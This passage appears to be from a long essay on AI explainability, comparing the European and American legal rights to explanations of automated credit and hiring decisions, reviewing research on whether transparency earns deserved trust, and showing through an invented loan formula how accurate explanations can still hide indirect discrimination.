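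The judges argued mainly from the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is chiefly to let people give their side or contest a decision. People cannot properly do either before they understand the reasons for the decision, so the judges concluded that the article provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's moral argument that people need explanations to speak up for themselves.

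The mention of the result matters because some national courts had required companies to disclose less. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor weighs across all cases. In the invented loan example, the applicant would learn that a missed payment lowers a score by six points, but not how she came to score 42.

The CJEU did not accept the formula as an explanation, although it was on the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. However complicated a company's system is, the person must be able to understand which of her data it used.

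This part of the ruling protects applicants from companies that would overwhelm them with code. It also helps companies that want to keep their formulas private, since they can now say that the law requires something else. Withholding the formula would be a pity in the case of the loan, where it fits on one line and a debt adviser could use it to recalculate the score. But the judges ruled only that the "mere communication" of a complex formula is insufficient. A lender can still supply its formula along with a plain account, and a court could decide that a particular applicant needs both.

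The judges also suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The lender could write that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 40,000. On its own, however, that sentence would not meet the rest of the judgment, because it omits her missed payment and her address, which the lender also used. The lender would come closer by listing all three facts and stating how much difference each could have made.

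The CJEU gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. Article 15 also gives her a general right to see her personal data, so she can check that. If the company never showed her the profile behind the refusal, she can demand it and an explanation of why it differed from the favourable result she received. But the court did not hold that an explanation must contain everything a person needs to test it herself.

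### Who weighs trade secrets

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secret.

The CJEU held that a country may not fix the outcome in advance in this way. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. A judge could examine the list and show CK all, part or none of it.

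In the loan case, the lender would no longer decide alone what to keep secret. A judge might let it keep its exact weights private but require it to tell the applicant which facts it used and how far she was from the cut-off.

American courts have been more willing to let companies keep their formulas secret. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest. The court accepted that the company's formula was proprietary and that nobody could explain the score, because there were separate reasons for the decision. That may be fair if those reasons would have been enough without the score, but a defendant who cannot see how COMPAS works will find it hard to argue that they were not enough.

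The European procedure is demanding for the person who uses it. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment in February 2025, partly because the CJEU suspended her case for over a year while it dealt with SCHUFA. Even then she did not have her explanation. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the case had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a ten-euro phone contract, so most will benefit only if companies change what they tell everyone.

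### Three European rights compared

The right that CK used applies only if a decision is fully automated, or if a score is so influential that it counts as a solely automated decision. Two newer laws drop this condition. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most ordinary consumer borrowing. Because it is a directive, each EU country has to put it into national law.

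| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the organisation processed | Any person affected by the decision | A consumer whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed |
| What triggers the right | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data |
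| What the organisation must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | Since 2 August 2026, but probably not yet to most systems in use | From 20 November 2026, through national laws |

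The differences matter most when a person makes the final decision. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, but a loan officer reads her file, thinks about it and refuses her, she probably has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of his decision. The Consumer Credit Directive does give her that right, because the assessment involved automated processing.

Article 86 could do the same for a rejected job candidate. It also covers the main elements of the decision, not just the software's output. An employer that interviews the 60 highest-ranked candidates might therefore have to tell the person ranked 84th that only the top 60 got interviews, as well as telling her her ranking.

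Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, which seems correct for ordinary consumer loans. But a sole trader who borrows for her business is not a consumer. If a bank employee decides on her loan with the help of a score, she may have no right to an explanation under the other two laws, and Article 86 could provide one.

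It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment delays the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but only those in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* that companies risk overlooking obligations if they assume that every deadline has moved.

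The delay may still affect Article 86 indirectly. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Under a separate clause for older systems, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before Chapter III takes effect, the AI Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Taken literally, the clause would exempt every recruitment tool that private employers use today, at least until December 2027.

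A candidate could reply that the legislators' reasons for the delay do not apply to her. They wanted to wait for technical standards and national authorities, but an employer can tell her why it rejected her without either. The amendment does not settle the point, so as of December 2026 she would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

### Choosing a method that satisfies the law

A company with a black-box model also has to decide which technical method could produce the explanations these laws require. Sovrano and colleagues rated explanation methods to answer this question for the AI Act, and gave LIME the lowest mark for stability. They find three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems. First, the company that builds a system must document its design and performance, mainly for the authorities. Second, it must give the organisations that use the system instructions on how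 to interpret its results. Third, a person affected by a decision can request an explanation under Article 86, but she does not see the documentation or the instructions.

A lawyer on the team sorted these duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers, and whether it comes before or after the decision. The team then worked out which properties an explanation needs to meet each duty, such as accuracy about the model's reasoning. A formula combines the ratings for those properties into a score between 0 and 1 for each explanation method under each legal article. SHAP got a 5 and LIME a 2 for leaving out facts that did not influence the model, but SHAP got only a 3 for covering the model's full rationale.

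The approach gives engineers and lawyers a shared list of properties to discuss, which many companies lack. The ratings deserve less weight because they are a small group's judgement of other people's research. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed every one. They warn that a high score does not prove that a method complies with the law.

They also left out the step in which someone puts a method's output into words for the person affected, because they think the law mostly governs an explanation's content and whether it is reasonably clear. After the phone contract case, it is hard to separate that step from compliance, since even an accurate table of SHAP values would fail the CJEU's test if CK could not understand it.

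### Must a company justify its decision as well?

Górski thinks that the whole search for better technical explanations is misdirected when the audience is a consumer. In his view such explanations create a "regulatory fiction", because a company complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing she can use. His argument runs as follows:

1. Technical methods of explanation came from the needs of developers, who use them to find faults and improve models.
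2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on to protect their interests.
3. The raw output of these methods does not provide it, and neither does a notice that AI was used.
4. The right to an explanation should therefore include a legal justification of the decision.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he does not expect human decision-makers to describe the workings of their brains. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. If she consults an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys credit scores from a bureau should meet the same standard.

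His evidence supports the claim about raw output. In one of his studies, people were unsure what to make of explanations made with LIME, SHAP and a similar tool, such as text with the parts that mattered most highlighted. Tax lawyers in another study found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. But neither group was reading a short letter about a refused loan, so the studies do not show that a technical explanation is useless once someone has put it into plain words. One of Górski's own examples suggests that it can be useful. A borrower learns that she would have got the loan if she were 50 or younger. That explanation is purely technical, but she could base an age discrimination claim on it.

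Separating justification from discovery is also risky, because a lender could persuasively justify its refusal by citing the applicant's missed payment even if her address had made the difference. A judge's written reasons can be considered separately from her thoughts because a higher court can examine whether they support the outcome, but usually nobody examines a lender's letter this way. The CJEU's requirement that an explanation describe what the company "actually applied" guards against misleading justifications, and any duty to justify would have to build on it. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. The requirement would then matter even more, since the reasons these models write are not always faithful.

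The wording of the law only partly supports Górski. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic, and Górski takes this as a sign that a technical account is not enough. But a lender can describe the effect of a missed payment without justifying that effect. Official European guidelines on automated decisions go further. According to Górski, companies should explain under these guidelines why they consider the categories of data they use relevant. He also says that Berlin's data protection authority already requires companies to justify automated decisions.

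The best basis for a duty to justify may lie outside the right to an explanation. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The consumer in Hesse could turn his question about his flat into a legal argument, at least against a lender, by disputing that the date he moved house is a financial or economic circumstance. An explanation would tell him that the lender had used the date, and the lender would then have to defend using it before a regulator or a court.

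This arrangement resembles the division between explaining and justifying in Leslie's definition of transparency. European law clearly requires companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected. It also requires companies to justify those decisions, but mostly to authorities and judges, and mostly under separate rules on data, credit and discrimination.

### American notices for refused credit

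The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses a consumer must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score.

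The regulation's official commentary suggests ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. In the invented loan example, she falls furthest below average on income and time at her address, so the lender might list "income" and "length of residence". Another method compares her with applicants who only just passed, which could rank the reasons differently.

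A lender can satisfy the rule in a few words. The commentary lets it write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the true reasons, even if she cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. She would learn less than the CJEU's judgment entitles CK to learn. However, the American lender must raise the subject without being asked, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

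## Whether transparency earns trust

People often hope that rules like these will increase trust in AI by making organisations more open about it. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, call for more transparent governance partly for this reason, and warn that society will miss out on the technology's benefits without public trust. A lender might hope that a refused applicant will accept its decision once she has read the reasons, but if the decision was wrong, she would be better off not accepting it.

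### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, widely defined as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone else does. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) adopts this definition. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person can rely on someone without trusting them. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, meaning that they deserve to be trusted.

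The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose work Kim and Routledge drew on for their right to an explanation, has written about how easily people confuse the three. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) points out that people tell pollsters they distrust companies and professions, then go on using their services. Anyone who seriously distrusts tap water can buy bottled water, so she takes drinking from the tap as some evidence of trust. Where people have no alternative, she thinks their behaviour shows very little about whether they trust. A lender therefore can't infer from strong demand that its customers trust it, because many may have nowhere else to borrow.

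In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill recommends judging whether someone is trustworthy by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable. The answer depends on the task. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise, the loan applicant could trust the lender's formula to predict defaults without trusting it to serve her interests, which it was not designed to do.

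Leslie's criterion concerns trustworthiness. He wants a project to be "worthy of public trust", and ties this to four technical objectives. For the loan formula, Leslie's definitions would mean roughly the following:

- **Accuracy:** it predicts correctly who will repay.
- **Reliability:** it behaves as its designers intended.
- **Security:** nobody can tamper with it or with the records it uses, and authorised staff can always get access.
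- **Robustness:** it keeps working under difficult conditions, such as when staff make mistakes or someone feeds it false data.

How the public feels about a formula doesn't show whether it meets any of the four objectives. A formula can also stop meeting them without being changed. Leslie warns that most models stay fixed after training while the world changes, so weights that suited borrowers before a recession may badly misjudge them afterwards.

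Honesty is not on this list because it is a quality of people, and Leslie separately asks everyone who works on a project to be honest. Striano (2024), in *The Vice of Transparency*, would extend honesty to the technology and have designers aim for it instead of transparency. That seems to misplace the duty, since a misleading refusal letter is the fault of whoever approved it.

Leslie also suggests that publishing an assessment of a project's social impact can build public confidence, and that openness can "strengthen the public narrative" and protect the project's reputation. These are reasonable hopes, but a team that cared only about its reputation could pursue them without making the system any safer.

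### The argument from evidence

The best argument that transparency supports trust does not assume that people should trust AI more:

1. An explanation gives people evidence about a system and those who run it.
2. The evidence helps people judge whether the system deserves their trust.
3. People then trust sound systems more and unsound systems less.
4. Transparency therefore brings trust closer to trustworthiness.

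This matches O'Neill's view of the right aim. In her talk she calls more trust "a stupid aim" and gives the example of Bernie Madoff, the American financier whose clients lost their savings because they trusted him too much. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, adds that misplaced trust can be valuable to people who dupe others, which is a reason to be wary when a company says it wants to build trust.

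An objection comes from O'Neill's own account of trust. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," she says. If the applicant could verify everything in the lender's letter, she would not need to trust the lender. She needs trust for the claims she can't verify, such as the claim that recent movers fell behind on their payments more often. Explanation would then be least useful for the claims that people have to take on trust.

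The objection is right about complete proof, but people can usually get partial proof. O'Neill thinks well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, in which people check some of what others tell them and form a view about the rest. The applicant knows her own income and how long she has lived at her address. If both are correct in the letter, and an employee answers her questions sensibly when she rings, she has some reason to believe the figures she can't check. The reason is modest, because a dishonest lender could also get her address right.

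The lender could offer the applicant better evidence by taking a risk. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it gives refunds without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. A lender could promise £200 to anyone whose refusal an independent body overturns on review. The promise would be expensive for a lender that made many mistakes, so the applicant would learn something from it about the lender's accuracy that she could not work out from the lender's formula.

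For some systems, people must rely on others to do nearly all the checking. Winfield and Jirotka observe that people trust airliners partly because the industry has strict safety certification and because investigators examine accidents in public view. Passengers depend on engineers and officials to read the reports for them, but somebody still has to judge whether the officials are trustworthy. The Boeing 737 Max, for example, had passed certification before the Lion Air crash.

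O'Neill herself doubts that transparency does much for trust. She says that trust "seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced", though this is her weakest evidence, because she argues in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to whether trust has declined. Her better point is that openness can make people less candid. An employer who knows that an employee will read his reference may write something bland. A lender whose lawyers expect every letter to reach court may do the same. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a briefing for business leaders, therefore ask organisations to communicate with people rather than merely disclose information.

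### Does an explanation give people evidence?

A lender's letter to an applicant is evidence that its system is sound only if sound lenders are more likely to send such a letter than unsound ones. Suppose the applicant thinks the system is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If 90 in 100 lenders of either kind would send her the same friendly letter, reading it should not change her mind. Now suppose the letter includes error rates confirmed by an outside auditor, and that 80 in 100 sound lenders could send it but only 20 in 100 unsound ones. Given 100 lenders of each kind, 80 sound lenders and 20 unsound ones could send the letter, so she should be 80% confident that the system is sound.

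An experiment with people who had just received a real decision shows how an explanation can raise trust without passing this test. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and careless graders. The idea for the experiment came from a university class where students were upset that some had harsher graders than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when he published the grades before and after it.

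Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three versions of the grade announcement. The first gave only the grade and its source, the learner's peers. The second also included an explanation that the course had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy, using an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The third also included each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had changed it. Learners answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

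| What the learner saw | Average trust, grade well below the learner's own estimate | Average trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure and the peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners disappointed with their grade trusted the grading much less than other learners did, unless they had read an explanation of the procedure and nothing more. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide some transparency but not too much. The evidence is thin. Only 34 learners saw the version that explained just the procedure, and the gap in trust closed partly because satisfied learners who saw it reported less trust than those who saw only their grade. Kizilcec treats this difference among satisfied learners as no real change. It may be due to chance, but chance could also explain some of the higher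 trust among disappointed learners who read the explanation.

It is also unclear whether the rise was a good thing. Few learners could have known what an expectation maximization algorithm was, and a course with faulty software could have sent them the same explanation. Kizilcec cites better evidence, earlier research in which such adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate, but the explanation did not mention it. Only the version that showed the original grades let learners check anything, and disappointed learners who saw it trusted the system least. They may have been confused, since people who saw this version said they understood the system less well. Or they may have seen that the algorithm had lowered the high grades their peers gave them. Kizilcec did not test which learners had received the wrong grade, so we cannot tell whose distrust was justified.

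### Does the evidence improve people's judgement?

Good evidence doesn't help people who can't use it to tell a sound output from a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants used a model to estimate the prices of New York flats, so they were more like loan officers who use a model than applicants affected by its output.

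In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same flats. About a fifth had no model to help them. The others saw identical predictions from a simple linear model that used either two facts about each flat or eight. Some saw how much each fact added to the predicted price, and others saw only the predicted price. For each flat, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

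People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so the clear presentation helped them understand it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have made better estimates by copying it. They said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

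The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 for three, without adjusting for the odd layout. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only a black box, even though seeing the $350,000 should have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened in the repeat. On a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

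The other two experiments suggest why. In one, 1,000 people gave an estimate before they saw the model and another afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's answer that a person moves:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10% risk of default, sees that the model puts it at 20% and settles on 15%, the officer has moved 5 of the 10 points towards the model, which is a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. Those who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the flat before the formula could distract them. In the remaining experiment, some people saw a note pointing out the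 unusual flats. With the note, the clear model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload. A lender could cheaply act on both results by having its officers read each file before they see the score and by flagging cases unlike those in its past records. The participants were members of the public who saw a few dozen flats at most, so a trained loan officer might use a formula better. But a loan applicant has even less practice than the participants, since she sees only one decision.

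How an organisation presents its evidence can also affect trust and behaviour differently. Jonaityte (2026) reviewed research on robo-advice (investment advice from software) and based the empirical claims on seven studies. One of them, by You and colleagues, compared ways of showing people how well an algorithm had predicted in the past. A summary could increase trust without making people less willing to take the advice, while a more elaborate account could overload them and make them less likely to take it. This supports putting one or two performance figures in the letter and the details elsewhere, although it does not show that people should have taken the advice.

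### What happens when people admit to using AI

An organisation could avoid overloading people by disclosing only that it used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on such disclosure. In all of them, people or organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors saw AI use disclosed in a firm's advertisement, and by 20% when a graphic designer told clients about using AI.

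These percentages are inexact because they depend on where the scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale that starts at 1 is 20%, but if the same scale started at 0, the fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%. The direction of the effect is more informative, and it was the same throughout. Milder wording did not prevent the effect, even when the notice said that a human had reviewed the output. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. It also remained when people already knew that AI was involved, so surprise can't be the whole explanation.

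A follow-up (2026) by Schilke and Reimann examined the reasons. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Only some were told that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a moderate difference. A randomly chosen person who had not seen the disclosure would trust him more than a randomly chosen person who had about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if disclosure had no effect. People who saw the disclosure also rated him as less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. A further experiment by the same researchers produced the same pattern.

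All this concerns trust in the person who uses AI, which can differ from trust in the AI. In a blog post on the 2025 paper, Glessmer (2025) quotes its finding that people trusted someone who used AI even less than an AI system that did the same task alone. If that holds for lending, a customer might trust a score more than a loan officer who consults it. Legislators who require human involvement presumably expect people to trust a person using AI more than AI alone.

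When disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, the lost trust may not have been deserved. The colleagues' reaction to the director may be sensible, because a man who leaves a dismissal letter to a chatbot may well care less about his staff. Someone who trusts him only because she does not know about the chatbot has at least partly misplaced her trust. Trusting someone less for using AI is a mistake only when the AI has no bearing on what they are trusted to do, as when an accountant uses it to check her spelling.

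The penalty still gives organisations a reason to keep quiet about using AI. *The transparency dilemma* found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. Suppose a firm loses 16 points of trust if it admits using AI and 32 if it is exposed. If it cares only about its reputation, it will hide its use of AI whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below half. Schilke and Reimann warn in the follow-up that a duty to disclose would then penalise those who obey it, and recommend strong enforcement if governments impose one. They also expect the penalty to shrink where using AI becomes normal.

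Most of this research compares a notice that AI was used with no notice. Such a notice gives people something to worry about but no way to find out whether the worry is justified. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a study of news readers, points out that little is known about how the level of detail changes the effect. The results are therefore a warning about letters that state only that "AI was used", but they are much weaker evidence about letters that give applicants the reasons for the decision.

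### How trust can move the wrong way

A lender with a bad system can raise trust by wording its explanations well. Without anyone lying, it might write ten versions of its refusal letter, send each to a thousand people and keep the version that brings in the fewest complaints. The winning letter will probably be warm, confident and hard to check, because a letter that showed the income on file would prompt complaints from people whose income was recorded wrongly. The worse the lender's records, the more complaints it would avoid by leaving them out. A language model could write such letters cheaply, and the reasons it gave might not be the actual reasons for the decision.

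A lender with a good system can lose trust by being honest about it. In the earlier example, 84 of every 100 people who scored about 42 would have repaid their loans. If the lender put that in its letter, most readers would be appalled that it had refused 84 reliable people to avoid 16 defaults. The refusals could still be justified at that cut-off, and there might be no better method available. Rival lenders with less accurate formulas would look better because they published nothing. Applicants need a comparison for the figure, such as the share of reliable borrowers whom human loan officers used to turn down.

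For this reason neither a rise nor a fall in average trust shows whether transparency has worked.

### What would count as success

Transparency succeeds if it helps people better judge which decisions deserve their trust. Suppose the lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly by its own standards, because of errors such as mistyped incomes. The table gives invented results for three letters. An objection counts as a sign that the person does not trust the decision.

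| Letter | Objections from the 20 wrongly refused | Objections from the other 80 | People who accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that "AI was used" | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Reassures people but gives them nothing to check | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Lists the facts the lender used and what would have changed the result | 15 | 8 | 77 |

The letter that lists the facts produces the least trust of the three, but it is the only one that helps the wrongly refused recognise their position. With this letter, 75% of the wrongly refused object, compared with 10% of the others. The reassuring letter doesn't help them, because the same share of each group, 5%, objects to it. A manager who measured trust by counting complaints would still choose the reassuring letter.

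By this standard, the clear formula in the experiments on flats failed, because it did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones. The note about unusual flats did better, though it mostly removed a disadvantage the formula had created. Neither Kizilcec's experiment nor the disclosure experiments can show whether transparency meets this standard, because they measured only how much trust people felt. The people in the warehouse study were also judging an imaginary director whose decision did not affect them.

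A more useful experiment would give people affected by decisions a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, vary the explanation, and count how many people object to each kind of decision. A lender could run a small version before launching a system, as part of the trials with lay people that Leslie recommends. It could give fifty lay people an invented applicant's payslip, tenancy agreement and refusal letter, put the wrong income in half of the letters, and count how many people notice the error.

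## Whether transparency prevents discrimination

A refused loan applicant can check her letter against her payslip and notice that the lender recorded the wrong income, but she can't tell from the letter whether the lender refuses people like her more often than others, because it covers only her own case. Yet many people want AI to be transparent mainly to protect against discrimination. Leslie argues that a team must be able to detect and reduce bias that may be "buried deep" in a model's inputs, inferences and structure, and that without interpretability this work "will remain incomplete".

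He reasons that models can pick up discriminatory patterns because they learn from records of societies where people have discriminated against one another. In a complex model, such a pattern may lie in a combination of inputs that nobody chose. A team that does not know about the pattern can hardly judge whether it is acceptable.

### Where unfairness enters

Leslie divides fairness into four kinds, which the table applies to the invented lender.

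| Kind of fairness | What it requires | How the lender could fail | Where someone could find the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Representative, relevant, accurate and up-to-date records | Its records include few recent migrants | The repayment records |
| Design | No unreasonable or morally objectionable targets, inputs or inferences | Time at an address stands in for age or migration | The formula, together with figures on who moves house |
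| Outcome | No discriminatory effect on people's lives | One group gets far fewer loans | Approval and error rates for each group |
| Implementation | Staff who can use the system responsibly and without bias | Officers overrule low scores only for customers they like | Records of when officers overrule the score |

Prejudice in old data is especially easy to miss. As with the recruitment software, if the lender tests a model against its officers' past opinions, a model that copies their prejudices will look accurate.

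Staff can also introduce unfairness into a sound system. Leslie distinguishes between officers who stop looking for faults because they trust the software and officers who follow it even when the file contradicts it.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a later workbook for civil servants, extends the list with application fairness, which concerns a system's purpose, and ecosystem fairness, which concerns the society and economy around it. A loan applicant can learn little of this from a refusal letter, which shows at most which inputs the lender used and how they affected her.

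### Who could use the information

Transparency might prevent discrimination by helping a system's builders, the people it affects or the wider public. Each group needs different information and faces different obstacles.

Builders can correct a bias before it harms anyone. An engineer who reads the loan formula might wonder why each year at an address earns two points, and check who tends to move. She has the model and the data, but if the formula predicts defaults well and her manager is happy, she may see no reason to check.

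The people affected by a decision have the strongest motive to complain, and one complaint can reveal a fault that the system's builders missed. But each person usually knows only her own case, and a lender that deliberately marked people down for their ethnicity would probably not say so in its letters to applicants.

Public scrutiny can work before anyone complains, because an organisation that has to defend its criteria may drop those it cannot defend. Leslie asks teams to publish a Fairness Position Statement, which explains in plain language the fairness standard a system has to meet. The statement will change little unless critics read it and can make the organisation respond.

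### A thousand true letters

The loan formula shows how little the affected people may be able to see. Suppose 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B all have an income of 30 thousand and one missed payment. Each starts with 20 points, gains 24 for income and loses 6 for the missed payment, which makes 38. To reach the 50 points needed for approval, they must have lived at the same address for six years. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B have done so, the approval rates are also 70% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.43. In American employment law, regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

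The lender sends out 1,000 refusals, 700 of them to group B. Each letter correctly lists the applicant's income, missed payment and time at her address, and states how many more years there would have got her the loan. An applicant from group B gets the same letter as one from group A with the same record. If she asks whether she would have got the loan as a member of group A, the lender can truthfully answer no, because the formula does not use her group. The letters are all accurate, but none of them shows the gap between the groups. To find it, someone would have to collect the decisions and know each applicant's group.

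The law calls this kind of harm indirect discrimination. Leslie and colleagues explain that it arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whereas direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Their example of indirect discrimination is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which disadvantages people of other nationalities however fluent they are. The loan letters could help to reveal direct discrimination, but indirect discrimination concerns the effect on a group. The gap does not prove that the lender broke the law, because the lender may have a good enough reason for its rule.

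How the lender measures fairness also matters. Suppose, in line with the earlier figures, that 90% of the people it approves repay and 84% of those it refuses would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Borrowers who repay | 630 of 700 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 252 of 300 (84%) | 588 of 700 (84%) |
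| Reliable applicants who get a loan | 630 of 882 (71%) | 270 of 858 (31%) |

The formula fails two of the definitions Leslie lists and satisfies a third. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, and true positive rate parity, which requires reliable people from each group to have the same chance of a loan. It fully satisfies positive predictive value parity, which requires approved borrowers from each group to repay equally often.

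Researchers have proved that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold when groups differ in how often their members repay loans, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) points out. A lender could still publish only its borrowers' repayment rates and call its formula fair. A useful Fairness Position Statement would therefore report how the system does on the definitions the team rejected as well as on the one it chose.

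### Proxies

Time at an address is a proxy in this example because it partly indicates which group a person belongs to. Leslie warns that hidden proxies can lead to implicit "redlining", a term that comes from American lenders' practice of marking Black neighbourhoods on maps and refusing mortgages there.

Reading the formula is not enough to find a proxy. The formula shows that each year at an address earns two points, but not that people in group B move more often. Judging even a completely interpretable model therefore requires outside data about the population. Deleting ethnicity from the application form does not help, because the proxy remains and the lender loses the information it needs to detect it.

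A combination of inputs can also be a proxy. Many men work part-time and many fathers pay for childcare, but an applicant who does both is more likely to be a mother. A black-box model could learn to give lower scores to applicants with this combination without anyone at the lender intending it. Approval rates would show that women get fewer loans, but the lender would have to examine the model to find out why.

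Removing a proxy is not always the right remedy. If recent movers do default more often, the lender may need to replace that information. It could look for a criterion that predicts repayment about as well but differs less between the groups, such as a record of paying rent on time, and then count the approvals again.

### What an auditor can find by counting

An auditor can compare a model's approval and error rates across groups without understanding how it works, even if it is a neural network that its own engineers cannot explain. She can also submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one fact. The two tests complement each other. If she changes only the ethnicity in a pair, the loan formula will pass because it does not use ethnicity, but comparing approval rates would still reveal the gap between ethnic groups.

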